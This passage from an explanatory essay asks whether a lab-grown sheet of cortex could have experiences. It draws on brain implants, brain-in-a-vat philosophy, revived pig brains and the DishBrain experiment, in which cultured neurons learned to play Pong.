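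Electrodes that penetrate the cortex need only about a tenth of the current and affect less tissue. Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues implanted 96 of them in a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years (*Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*). *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* reports that 88 of the electrodes produced phosphenes, and that electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart could produce separate ones. After training, she recognised letters such as I, L, C, V and O. This time the researchers could stimulate several electrodes at once, but people still often see a different pattern from the one the engineer intended.

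The largest of these visual implants is in a trial in Chicago. Illinois Tech's *Third Successful Implantation of Wireless Visual Prosthesis Brain Implant* (2026) reports that surgeons gave a third volunteer 544 electrodes. The first two volunteers had 400 and 512, according to *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing*. The university says the implant helps people get about and do basic visual tasks, but it doesn't describe anything like ordinary sight.

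People also have to learn what phosphenes mean. *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology* says that users of retinal implants, which produce phosphenes by stimulating the eye, built up a personal "lexicon of flashes" with the help of memory, touch and hearing. A sheet of cortex whose other senses were equally artificial would have nothing more reliable to check the flashes against.

### Speech and movement without muscles

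Output devices now work better than the visual implants. A brain–computer interface records activity in the cortex and translates it into commands for a machine. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He has 256 electrodes in the area of motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a program estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he intends. A language model then finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000.

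In nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, producing almost two million words and keeping a full-time job. His average speed was 56 words a minute. He rated 53 per cent of his sentences as exactly right without correction, corrected another 13 per cent himself, and rated 26 per cent as mostly right. The system did better when he read sentences from a screen:

| Task | Words per minute | Words correct |
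|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud, with some voice | 30.6 | More than 99% |
| Mouthing the words silently | 49.7 | 96.5% |

For comparison, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts natural conversation at 160 words a minute and smartphone typing at 36.

Another interface lets people type by attempting to move their fingers. Neuroscience News reports a top speed of 22 words a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. The fastest user, a man paralysed by a spinal cord injury, began at 30 to 40 characters a minute and reached 110 with practice. According to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, the decoder's design stayed the same throughout and its accuracy was stable, which suggests that much of the improvement came from his brain learning the task.

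The man with ALS can also move a computer cursor by imagining hand movements, although his electrodes are in the speech area. He controls it about as well as people whose electrodes are in the hand area. This suggests that the recording site matters less than one might expect, at least in someone who has already learned to move a hand.

Both men had used real mouths and hands for decades before they became paralysed. Researchers calibrated the speech decoder by asking the man to try to say given sentences and matching the activity in his cortex to the words. This would not work with a newly grown sheet, because it would not understand the request or intend to say "hello". An engineer would have to choose a fairly arbitrary link between its activity and the virtual limbs, and hope that the sheet learned to use it. The typist's improvement is encouraging, but the sheet would have a harder task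 because, unlike him, it would not start out knowing what it was trying to do.

### How much information gets through

A rough calculation shows how far these devices are from matching natural inputs and outputs. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Each human optic nerve has about a million fibres, and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea pig retinas, that a fibre carries roughly 9 bits a second. So one eye sends the brain something like:

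1,000,000 fibres × 9 bits per second = 9 million bits per second

Now suppose that each of the 544 electrodes in the Chicago implant produced its own spot of light at any of four brightness levels (2 bits), and that every spot could change ten times a second:

544 electrodes × 2 bits × 10 changes per second ≈ 11,000 bits per second

That is about 800 times less than one eye provides, and even this estimate is generous, because some electrodes produce no spot and neighbouring spots interfere with one another. The woman with 96 electrodes could tell five letters apart, so each letter she recognised conveyed only about 2.3 bits.

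The speech interface conveys information at a rate much closer to normal. English is fairly predictable, so a word in a sentence carries perhaps 6 bits. At 56 words a minute, the interface conveys about 5.6 bits a second, or a little less after allowing for errors. Ordinary conversation conveys about 16 bits a second, not counting tone of voice. The cursor conveys 2.9 bits a second.

| | Artificial | Natural | Natural ÷ artificial |
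|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 11,000 bits per second at best | 9 million, from one eye | About 800 |
| Speech | 5.6 bits per second | 16 | About 3 |

Speech is an unusually easy output to replace, though, because the language model can fill gaps in the recording with likely words. There is no equally good model for predicting how a body will move when, for example, it climbs over a sofa.

More electrodes would improve artificial vision, but a shortage of channels can't fully explain its poor results. A cochlear implant has at most 22 electrodes in place of about 30,000 auditory nerve fibres, yet many users understand speech. This is partly because speech remains intelligible with much of its detail removed, and probably also because the signal enters at the nerve, so the brainstem and thalamus can still process it in roughly the usual way. Electrodes in the cortex have to supply the results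 of that processing, and each one simultaneously activates many neurons that would normally fire at different times. The sheet in the thought experiment would receive all its signals in the cortex, where engineers have had the least success.

*Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation* (2017) suggests that usefully linking a human brain to an emulated one would require recording from at least 500 neurons, and ideally 500,000, in time windows of 50 to 100 milliseconds. These figures are guesses for a brain that still has its own senses, and a cortical sheet that depended on the link for all its inputs and outputs might need more. A simulated cortex would avoid the hardware problem because a programmer could set every neuron's input directly, but the programmer would still have to know what signals to send.

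### What the subjects already had

All these subjects had a thalamus, a brainstem and a body. In the ferrets, the rerouted signals passed through the thalamus, as they do with cochlear implants and sensory substitution. Visual implants bypass the thalamus, but the visual cortex they stimulate still exchanges signals with it. The speech interface records directly from the cortex, but circuits through the basal ganglia and cerebellum still influence the motor areas. So the evidence for claim 3 is good when most of the brain is intact. No one has tested whether artificial signals could also replace what the thalamus does, as the sheet would require, and all these subjects still received signals from the heart, lungs and gut.

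Most of the human subjects had also experienced years of normal sensation. The Chicago trial accepts only people who had normal or nearly normal sight for at least their first ten years. This restriction makes sense because an adult's cortex can keep its old associations when its inputs change. For example, Hurley and Noë discuss people who have lost an arm and feel a touch on the face on the missing arm too. The usual explanation is that signals from the face have spread into the cortex that used to serve the arm, where they still produce the feeling of an arm.

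In people blind from birth or early childhood, the visual cortex can become active when they read Braille with their fingers. When researchers disrupted it with magnetic pulses, these readers made mistakes and reported missing or extra dots. In sighted people, the same pulses disturb vision but not touch. Because the blind readers could describe what they felt, they provide better evidence against Block's doubt than the ferrets do. Early experience seems able to change both what an area of cortex does and what kind of experience it contributes to.

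Whether an area takes on a new role doesn't depend only on how early the change comes. Hurley and Noë point out that some people born without arms have phantom arms, which suggests that the cortex doesn't get all its organisation from the senses. They suspect that an area's role depends on how signals change as a person moves and acts, which would fit the reports of blind people who controlled their own cameras.

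Elon Musk has suggested that Blindsight, a visual implant from his company Neuralink, could give sight even to people born blind. Veja's *Neuralink, de Musk, diz que implante para devolver visão a cegos* found no public confirmation that anyone has received the implant. In the main published result, a monkey looked towards an artificial spot on at least two-thirds of trials. The Braille studies give reason for caution about people born blind, because current in their visual cortex might produce a feeling of touch, or nothing they could recognise as light.

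Restoring a sense organ doesn't immediately restore perception either. In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested five young people in India soon after surgery to treat blindness from birth. They could tell simple objects apart by sight, but after feeling an object, they did little better than chance at picking it out by sight from a pair. Those tested again later did much better, some within about a week. A sheet receiving its first signals might likewise have visual experiences before it could perceive a chair as something to walk around.

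Children born deaf often learn to speak well if they receive a cochlear implant in the first year or two of life. Adults born deaf who receive their first implant usually hear sounds but often can't learn to understand speech by listening alone. If a grown sheet has a similar sensitive period, its artificial senses would have to be working while the tissue was still developing. Even then it would start with less than any of these people had, because someone born deaf can see and feel from birth and can use those senses to interpret a new one.

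## A brain in a vat and the machines that replace its body

Everyone in the previous section who received artificial signals also had a body. Philosophers have long used an imaginary case to ask what would happen without one. In it, surgeons remove a person's brain, keep it alive in a vat of nutrients and connect its nerve endings to a computer, which sends the signals the brain would have received in the person's head. Philosophers usually conclude that the brain would notice no difference.

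Supporters of the embodiment thesis think this verdict is too hasty because the story leaves out what the vat has to do. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) try to fill in those details. They defend the "enactive" view that consciousness is a process by which a whole organism keeps itself alive while interacting with its surroundings. They conclude that a vat able to do what the story requires would itself be a body.

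### What a vat has to supply

The brain needs a fluid to deliver oxygen and glucose and remove waste, and a pump to circulate it. Blood flow would have to adjust to local activity, because neurons need more blood when they are active, and nearby vessels normally widen to provide it. An engineer could keep the brain's own vessels or build artificial ones that responded just as well to local demand.

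The fluid's chemistry also has to stay within narrow limits. *Embodiment or Envatment?* (Cosmelli and Thompson, 2010), an earlier version of the argument, uses glucose as an example. The brain influences the whole body's glucose supply by signalling to the adrenal glands, which release cortisol and adrenaline. These hormones raise blood glucose, and cortisol also acts on receptors in the brain that adjust the original signal. Similar loops control salts and water. The brain's needs change with its activity from moment to moment, so Cosmelli and Thompson argue that the brain would have to regulate the vat as much as the vat regulated it.

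The vat would also have to supply signals from the world. To reproduce normal vision, a device would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve and change the pattern whenever the brain sent a command to move the eyes. The stimulation would also make neurons more active, so the life support would have to compensate immediately. Thompson and Cosmelli think the only practical solution is to give the brain artificial sensors and limbs that it controls. They call the resulting vat, which regulates itself and acts in the world, a surrogate body.

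### How much of this does a mind need?

Thompson and Cosmelli's argument allows for an artificial body. By "body" they mean a certain functional organisation, which they say need not be made of the same material as ours, so a surrogate could consist of pumps, tubes and motors. Someone who wanted to connect a grown cortex to a robot could accept the argument so far and use it as a list of the parts they need. The disagreement would be about what had the mind, since Thompson and Cosmelli would attribute it to the cortex and the machinery together.

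The list is also long because they ask what a brain would need to work exactly as it does in its body, whereas the sheet of cortex only has to have some experience. They accept that a brain might be conscious without a perfect match. They quote the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who suspects that a brain with realistic imitations of bodily signals would have some mind, but doubts that it would be a normal one.

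The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro finds this confused. He argues that if the imitation is exact, the mind should be normal, and if an exact imitation is impossible, so is the thought experiment. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that tiny differences can have large effects on a brain's activity, and that most of its inputs result from its own earlier activity. They conclude that a brain in a vat would soon diverge from its twin in a body. That is plausible, but diverging doesn't have to mean losing a mind, since identical twins also diverge and both still have minds.

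Their preference for real limbs over virtual ones is the least convincing part of their argument. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they argue that no computer could calculate the right stimulation for everything the brain might do, or store all the possibilities in advance. But a computer need not prepare for every possibility. A video game, for example, calculates each view only after the player turns. One eye sends the brain 9 million bits a second, roughly the data rate of a high-definition film stream. Delivering the right pulses to a million separate fibres is far beyond present technology, but connecting a robot's camera to the brain would pose the same difficulty.

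The more serious part of the argument is about the traditional thought experiment, which takes the body away but keeps the brain's activity constant. Thompson and Cosmelli say this is impossible because brain and body constantly change each other, and they infer that the body belongs to the physical basis of consciousness. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have criticised similar inferences in other debates about the mind. A singer and a pianist may adjust to each other from moment to moment without the piano becoming part of the singer's voice.

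Cosmelli and Thompson answer that nobody has clear criteria for distinguishing the causes of consciousness from its parts. They are right, but that is no more reason to count the body as a part than to leave it out. A better guide is what happens when a machine replaces an organ. A machine can take over from the heart, and a pump and an algorithm can take over much of the glucose control in some people with diabetes. The pump and algorithm work quite differently from a pancreas, but their users don't seem to lose part of their minds, so glucose control looks like an enabling condition too.

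### Pig brains outside the body

In 2019 researchers at Yale published the best-known attempt to keep a large brain going outside the body. They used 32 brains from pigs that had already died at a food-processing plant (Greshko, 2019, *Pig brains partially revived hours after death*). *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* reports that the brains went four hours without circulation, then spent six hours connected to a machine called BrainEx. The machine pumped an artificial fluid containing haemoglobin through the brain's arteries in pulses like a heartbeat. *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* compares it to a blood oxygenator combined with a dialysis machine.

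Vrselja (2019) reports that fewer cells died than otherwise would have, blood vessels could widen again and some synapses were active. The brains took in oxygen and sugar and gave off carbon dioxide. Science News' *Dead pig brains bathed in artificial fluid showed signs of cellular life* adds that individual neurons in slices of the tissue could still fire. But organised electrical activity across the whole brain did not return.

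The researchers did not want consciousness to return, so they monitored the brains constantly and were ready to use anaesthesia and cooling if they saw signs of it, according to KQED's *Mind blowing ethical issues as brains of dead pigs are partially revived* (2019). The fluid also contained lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug that dampens the activity of neurons, which they hoped would help to preserve the cells. PBS's *Scientists Partially Restore Function in Dead Pigs' Brains* notes that the drug could have hidden organised activity, although the researchers thought this unlikely. They had washed the drug out of the slices in which neurons fired, so that firing doesn't show whether the drug hid organised activity in the whole brains.

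Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*, did get organised activity back. They wanted to know whether the liver affects how well the brain recovers after the heart stops. They pumped a fluid based on whole blood through isolated pig brains for six hours, with or without a working liver in the circuit, and looked for alpha and beta waves, rhythms that are common in waking brains:

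| Time without blood flow | Liver attached | Alpha or beta waves |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 minutes | No | Returned, but faded after 3 to 5 hours in four of five brains |
| About 14 minutes | Yes | Lasted until the end in all five |
| 30 minutes | Yes | Returned in all five and lasted until the end in four |
| 50 minutes | Yes | Lasted until the end in all five |
| 60 minutes | Yes | Returned in every brain, then disappeared |
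| 240 minutes | Yes | None |

The last row suggests that four hours without blood might have silenced the Yale brains even without the drug, although the two machines and fluids were different.

These results support Cosmelli and Thompson's point that a brain needs more than oxygen and sugar. The liver makes ketones, which the brain can use as fuel, and without a liver the fluid contained much less of one of them. But a laboratory might be able to add the missing chemicals, so the experiment gives no reason to think the liver is part of the mind. The brains also had no eyes or limbs, real or artificial, so alpha and beta waves can evidently continue for at least six hours without any exchange of signals with the world.

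Guo and colleagues describe these waves as signs of conscious activity, which is too strong, because some people in comas have alpha waves and some sedatives increase beta waves. A complexity test like the one discussed earlier for islands of awareness would have been more informative. Still, it would be rash to assume that these brains felt nothing. They kept their thalamus and brainstem, unlike the isolated hemispheres in children, which probably explains why they produced more than slow waves. So the experiment makes a conscious brain in a vat more plausible, but it is much weaker evidence for a conscious cortex in a vat.

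### Three versions of the embodiment objection

The mildest version of the objection is that the body is an enabling condition for the mind, because it keeps the brain alive and active. Almost everyone accepts this, but a machine could in principle keep the brain alive and active instead. A stronger version is that the body is a constituent of the mind, meaning that it is part of the mind itself.

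A third version concerns what experience is for. Damasio holds that the brain continually maps the state of the body to regulate it, and that a basic feeling of self arises from this process. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a related view of Anil Seth's, that the function of consciousness is to regulate a precarious body that has to keep itself in existence. On this version, a brain with nothing to keep alive would have no reason to feel anything, however much information it received.

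People who have lost contact with much of their body provide a partial test. A complete spinal cord injury high in the neck removes feeling and voluntary movement below it, and the person may need a ventilator to breathe. Ian Waterman, a British man whom the neurologist Jonathan Cole has described in detail, had an illness at 19 and lost his sense of touch below the neck, along with his sense of where his limbs were. He could still feel pain and temperature, and he learned to move again by watching his limbs. Nobody doubts that he and people with high spinal injuries are conscious.

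The same is true of locked-in patients. Marcello Massimini, interviewed in *Finding islands in the uncharted waters of consciousness* (Farrow, 2020), sees no reason why cutting the last nerve fibre to such a patient's eyelid would end their inner life. These cases count heavily against the constituent version if the relevant part of the body is the part that moves and touches things. They count less against the third version, because the vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord and still carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem after a spinal injury. Hormones also still reach the brain through the blood. Heart transplant recipients remain conscious after surgery cuts the nerves to the heart, but they keep their other connections. No known patient has lost all of them and been able to describe the result.

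If feelings depend on signals from the body, losing many of these signals should at least weaken emotion. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who was himself paralysed, reported interviews with 25 men with spinal injuries. Many said their anger and fear had become weaker, especially those with injuries higher on the spinal cord. But in 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues found that people with spinal injuries still had intense emotions, and some said their fear was stronger than before. Both studies relied on people's memories of how they had felt before their injury. Emotion doesn't seem to depend on signals from below the neck, though they may add something to it.

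The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that experience depends on the brain alone. People can feel pain in a lost limb, but they lose the feeling of a body part if the brain area that represents it is damaged. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that being conscious at all also depends on the subcortical structures that regulate the body. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the cortex does everything. But since these structures are part of the brain, it is more of a problem for the sheet of cortex than for a whole brain in a vat.

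Andy Clark, another philosopher, argues that consciousness may depend on neurons firing together with millisecond precision, and that the body is too slow to take part. In *Minding the Body*, Hanna summarises Clark's conclusion that the body and the world only causally support the brain's mechanisms of consciousness. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that fast processes in the brain could be necessary for consciousness without being sufficient. They are right, so Clark's argument doesn't rule out a contribution from the body.

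They also compare a brain without a body to a stomach without one, which wouldn't be digesting anything even if it went through all its usual internal states. But digestion by definition requires food, whereas the two sides disagree about whether experience requires a world. Seeing a tree may require a tree, but a dreamer can have the experience without one.

Tim Bayne told Scientific American that he is tempted by the idea of a completely isolated conscious brain, but that many researchers think consciousness evolved to help moving organisms deal with their surroundings. This could explain why animals have it, but a trait can persist without the use it evolved for, as legs do in someone confined to bed.

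### Having something at stake

Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023), in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, develop the third version in more detail. They give three arguments against the idea that large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, might soon be conscious. Each argument applies differently to a sheet of living cortex.

They argue that text is a very poor substitute for what an animal senses. They accept that engineers could provide richer data, but they don't think data alone would produce consciousness. What an animal perceives depends on its needs and goals, so there must already be an agent for the world to matter to. A virtual room would therefore give the cortical sheet suitable inputs without necessarily giving it a point of view.

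Their argument about architecture draws on dendritic integration theory, which Aru and Larkum helped to develop. The theory concerns large neurons in the fifth layer of the cortex. Branches near the cell body receive sensory signals, while branches higher up receive feedback from other parts of the cortex. In a conscious brain, these signals can combine and make the neuron fire in rapid bursts. Under anaesthesia the neuron can still fire, but the feedback no longer influences it. Experiments suggest that the thalamus may control whether the signals combine, through a specific type of receptor.

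A grown sheet could have these neurons, which language models lack, but without a thalamus the coupling might never switch on. An artificial thalamus would have to switch it on as well as prevent slow waves, or perhaps a drug acting on the receptors could switch it on instead. The theory may be wrong, since anaesthetics have many other effects that could explain the loss of consciousness. But it gives engineers a more specific function to replace than general arousal.

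The remaining argument starts from the fact that a living thing has something to lose at several levels. If a cell can't release energy from food, it dies; if enough cells die, an organ fails, and then the organism dies too. A language model, by contrast, loses nothing when someone switches it off. Aru and colleagues suggest that consciousness might be inseparable from this kind of living organisation, much as a cell can't get energy from a simulation of its chemistry. They explicitly do not claim that only living systems can be conscious.

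The cells in a grown sheet could die, but the pump would feed them whatever the sheet did. An engineer could instead make the flow of glucose depend on whether the virtual body found food, so that a sheet that steered the body badly would starve. If the third version is right, this cruel arrangement would make experience more likely.

But having something at stake doesn't seem to be enough. A patient under general anaesthesia may be close to death and feel nothing, while a patient whose machines are working perfectly can be terrified. A defender of the third version can reply that feelings arise from brain systems that evolved to manage the body, and that these systems can keep working when a machine takes over. This is reasonable, but it makes the brain's regulatory systems more important than the body. Most of those systems are in the subcortex, so the sheet would still lack them.

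### A hologram in the cortex

A recent theory takes almost the opposite view of the body. In July 2026 the Indian newspaper Mint and several American papers ran a column by Andreas Kluth about a new study of consciousness. Kluth (2026), in *We're one step closer to understanding consciousness*, says its two authors can conceive of ways to create consciousness outside a living body, in effect a brain in a vat. The study is by Kirkeby-Hinrup and Stoll (2026), in *Naturalizing perceptual experience*, a philosopher and a neuroscientist, and its argument has four main steps:

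1. An active neuron in the cortex is often so close to firing that a few ions leaking randomly through its membrane can decide whether it fires. Neurons in a spinal reflex are much less sensitive to this noise.
2. Each ion behaves as a quantum system, with a range of possible positions and speeds rather than definite ones.
3. The waves that describe these possibilities interfere at the neurons' membranes, which record the pattern as a photographic plate records a hologram. The network's previous state does the job of the reference beam, the light against which an ordinary hologram is recorded.
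4. The resulting image is the experience. Nobody else can see it, because nobody else can recreate the reference beam.

According to Kirkeby-Hinrup and Stoll, a system of any size with the right membranes and the right sensitivity to noise would have experiences, even if engineers built it. Kirkeby-Hinrup told Kluth that people might one day "bioprint" suitable surfaces and supply them with energy. On this view, the body would matter only because it delivers signals and keeps the tissue working.

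This would strongly support claim 1, perhaps so strongly that the theory is suspect. The theory ties experience to periods when cortical neurons are close to firing, but such periods also occur between the silences of slow waves. The theory therefore seems to imply that isolated hemispheres, and even slices of cortex in a dish, have brief moments of experience.

The physics is also doubtful. The theory requires sodium ions to remain in an uncertain quantum state for at least 0.4 milliseconds, and Kirkeby-Hinrup and Stoll cite calculations that allow this. But the physicist Max Tegmark, whose criteria they use, calculated in 2000 that such states in a firing neuron would last far less than a trillionth of a second. Measurements could help to settle this. The theory also predicts, for example, that changing the balance of fats in neurons' membranes should change how rich people's experiences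 are, but there is no evidence of this yet.

Kirkeby-Hinrup and Stoll also cite a French civil servant who led a fairly normal life even though, they say, 90 per cent of his brain was missing. His scans showed that fluid had squeezed his brain into a thin layer, but nobody counted the neurons to find out how many he had lost.

Even if the first three steps were correct, the fourth would need its own argument. An ordinary hologram produces an image, but someone has to look at it. The claim that only the brain can perceive its own hologram assumes that the brain can already perceive. Kluth writes that scientists can now explain why mammals are conscious and plants are not, but the explanation is still a hypothesis with very little direct support.

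### What a brain in a vat could think about

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the brain in a vat to ask a different question about meaning. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he imagines that everyone has always been a brain in a vat, with automatic machinery that came into existence by chance. The brains have experiences just like ours, including that of seeing trees, and they use the word "tree". Putnam argues that their word doesn't refer to trees.

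He compares this to an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant hasn't drawn Churchill, because it has never had contact with him, and resemblance isn't enough. Similarly, no tree or person who has seen one has ever affected the brains. If their word "tree" refers to anything, it refers to whatever in the computer regularly causes their experiences of trees.

Putnam uses this to argue that the sentence "I am a brain in a vat" can't be true:

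1. If the speaker has always been a brain in a vat, the speaker's word "vat" doesn't refer to real vats.
2. The sentence then doesn't mean that the speaker is in a real vat, so the fact that the speaker is in one doesn't make it true.
3. If the speaker isn't a brain in a vat, the sentence is plainly false.

Philosophers still disagree about whether this argument refutes the sceptic. It limits what a brain in a vat can think about but leaves open whether the brain thinks. Putnam supposes that the brains have experiences like ours. Pain can hurt without referring to anything, so a sheet of cortex that can't think about trees could still suffer.

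Cosmelli and Thompson mention two other views. Some philosophers hold that a brain in a vat would have no real beliefs, and others that its beliefs would be about its artificial surroundings. On the second view, the sheet could know that there was a chair in front of it, but the chair would be a pattern in the computer.

What the sheet could think about would also depend on its history. An adult whose brain went into the vat yesterday could still think about real trees, because of years of contact with them. A newly grown sheet would have no such past, but the programmers of its virtual room would have seen real chairs and copied them. Putnam deliberately excluded this kind of connection from his story, and it is debatable whether such an indirect link is enough for the sheet to think about real chairs. A robot in a real room would avoid the problem, because real chairs would cause the sheet's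 signals. The choice between a robot and a virtual body may therefore matter more for what the sheet can think about than for whether it has experiences.

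## Cultured neurons connected to a simulated game

Laboratories have connected living cortical cells to simple virtual worlds, with no body, brainstem or thalamus attached. The best-known system is DishBrain, which the Melbourne company Cortical Labs developed with university researchers. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reports that a thin layer of cortical cells learned to play a simplified Pong, the arcade game in which a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball.

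### How the cells played

Some of the cells came from the cortex of mouse embryos, and the researchers grew others from human stem cells. They spread roughly 800,000 to a million cells over a chip with about 26,000 electrodes, where the neurons grew a tangle of connections. A program then simulated the game and exchanged signals with the cells:

1. **Ball position.** Eight electrodes carried the input. The choice of electrode depended on how high the ball was relative to the paddle. The pulses came 4 times a second when the ball was at the far wall and 40 times a second when it reached the paddle's side.
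2. **Paddle movement.** Every 10 milliseconds, the program counted the neurons' impulses in two sets of areas elsewhere on the chip. More activity in one set moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.
3. **After a hit.** All eight electrodes pulsed together, 100 times a second, for a tenth of a second.
4. **After a miss.** For four seconds the cells received pulses of twice the usual voltage, at random electrodes and random times, at a rate of five a second. After a pause, the ball set off again in a random direction.

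The cells received pulses, not a picture of the game. Scientific American explains that the researchers converted the pulses and the cells' responses into a picture for human viewers. The NESS (2022), a science blog, calls Pong essentially a metaphor because the same signals could represent many other games. That is true, but the visual cortex doesn't receive pictures either. DishBrain is relevant to the thought experiment because the cells' activity changed their next input in a consistent way, as it would for a sheet of cortex with a virtual body.

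The input carried only about 120 bits a second, though, with forty pulses a second, each at one of eight places (3 bits). One human eye sends the brain about 75,000 times as much.

### What improved

Each culture played for 20 minutes at a time. Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes with the rest, mainly by average rally length, the number of hits for each miss. They ran 399 sessions, including three kinds of control:

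| What moved the paddle | Sessions | Change in average rally length |
|---|---|---|
| Human cells | 138 | Longer (t = 10.44) |
| Mouse cells | 101 | Longer (t = 6.15) |
| A chip with fluid but no cells | 80 | No significant change |
| Cells that received no signals about the ball | 42 | No significant change |
| Random noise in a computer | 38 | No significant change |

Dividing each t value by the square root of the number of sessions gives the average improvement relative to how much it varied between sessions. The improvement was about 0.9 standard deviations for the human cells and 0.6 for the mouse cells. These are fairly large effects, but the cells still played poorly. Kagan and colleagues counted any rally of more than three hits as long.

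In the first five minutes, the human cells did significantly worse than the chips with no cells, so part of their improvement was catching up, although they finished ahead of every control group. The 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures. Sessions with the same culture are not independent, so the published p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ overstates how certain the result is.

Other measures gave mostly similar results. Both kinds of cell missed the opening ball less often as a session went on, though the final difference between the mouse cells and the empty chips was not statistically significant. Moving the paddle more doesn't explain the improvement, because the random noise moved it more than the cells did but didn't produce better play. Human kidney cells, which don't produce electrical impulses, showed no learning.

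In the pilot tests, the program sometimes counted its own pulses as activity in the cells, which may have made even the controls appear to play. For the main experiments, the researchers programmed it to discard readings taken while it was sending a pulse.

The cells did not clearly improve from one day to the next, and seemed to learn the game from scratch in each session. Kagan and colleagues say this is to be expected because cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory. In a living brain the cortex does store lasting memories, but it needs the hippocampus, an older structure beside the neocortex, to form many of them.

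### Does the feedback matter?

In another 486 sessions, the researchers varied what happened after a miss. Some cultures received the usual random pulses. For others, the program stopped all stimulation for the same length of time, then restarted the ball in a random direction. These cultures also received no signal for a hit. In a third version, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and the game continued.

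Only the cultures with full feedback improved during a session, although those that received silence did somewhat better than those whose game carried on. Signals about the ball's position were therefore not enough by themselves to produce improvement.

A stricter control, which the experiment lacked, would be to record all the pulses that one culture receives while it plays and deliver them to a second culture, whose own activity would not affect them. If the second culture changed in the same way, the pulses would explain the change without the loop. Kagan and colleagues suggest that future experiments separate the stimulation from the simulated world in this way.

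### Why would cells avoid a miss?

An experimenter can reward a rat with food, but a dish of cortical cells has no appetite. Kagan and colleagues took their feedback from the free energy principle, a theory that one of them, the neuroscientist Karl Friston, developed. It holds that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were trying to make its input less surprising. "Surprise" here is a mathematical quantity and need not involve any feeling:

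surprise = −log₂(probability of the input, according to the system's model)

If each random pulse after a miss is equally likely to arrive at any of the eight electrodes, even a perfect model gives each electrode a probability of 1/8, so each pulse has a surprise of 3 bits. Five pulses a second for four seconds makes 20 pulses, or 60 bits, and their random timing adds more surprise. After a hit, the electrodes all pulse together in a fixed rhythm, which would carry almost no surprise for a network that had adapted to it.

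A system can't usually calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of its input. The theory says that it reduces a related quantity instead. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, give the formula, which in words is:

free energy = surprise + error in the system's estimate of what caused the input

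The error can't be less than zero, so free energy is always at least as large as surprise, and keeping free energy low keeps surprise low too. The system can do this by improving its model or by acting so that its input becomes easier to predict. No model can predict random pulses, so the network should come to act in ways that prevent them, which in DishBrain means hitting the ball.

To test this, Kagan and colleagues measured how varied the cells' activity was, as a stand-in for surprise. Activity was less varied during play than at rest, and became more varied after the random pulses, as they had predicted. But silence after a miss also made it more varied. When they adjusted the measure for the number of impulses, silence produced higher values than the random pulses, although the cells learned less from it. The researchers describe the results as supportive but not conclusive.

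Kagan and colleagues also discuss a simpler explanation. Rapid pulses can strengthen the connections between neurons, so the burst after a hit may preserve the pattern of connections that produced the hit, and the random pulses after a miss may disrupt the pattern that produced the miss. Patterns that return the ball would then tend to survive without the network predicting anything. In the 1940s the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that worked on a similar principle. It changed its own settings at random whenever its readings left a certain range, and stopped once the readings stayed within that range.

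The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the stimulation after hits and misses differed in voltage, rate and duration as well as in predictability. To test between them, researchers would need to vary only the predictability. Patel and colleagues, who include Kagan, acknowledge that explaining the results in terms of free energy can make it hard to identify the biological mechanism behind any learning, or to show that a proposed mechanism is wrong. Under either explanation, the cells can avoid the random pulses without finding them unpleasant.

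### The argument over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues wrote that the cells displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior", and used "sentience" in the title of their paper. Thirty scientists objected in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They said the paper had provoked a widespread and legitimate negative reaction among scientists.

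The paper defines a system as sentient if it is "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In their reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) say they meant the term to be deflationary. In research on the free energy principle, "surprise" and "belief" also have technical meanings that don't imply a feeling or an opinion. They add that researchers have published at least 71 definitions of intelligence, many of which fit their use of that word. They deny trying to create a stir, and propose that papers include glossaries until the field agrees on its terms.

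By Kagan and colleagues' definition, the cells probably were sentient, but so is a thermostat that learns when a family gets up and adjusts the heating to suit. Most readers take "sentience" to mean the capacity to feel, and the experiment provides no evidence of that. A glossary wouldn't have helped people who saw only the title. The reply also says that this usage supports current work on testing theories of consciousness, and that connection makes it harder to separate the technical meaning from the ordinary one.

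Balci and colleagues also complained that the paper left out earlier research. Kagan and colleagues accept that the introduction did not cite it, which they attribute to lack of space. Researchers had connected cultured neurons to a simulation in a closed loop before. In 2001, for example, Steve Potter's group described a culture of rat cortical neurons that controlled a simulated animal and received pulses in response to its movements.

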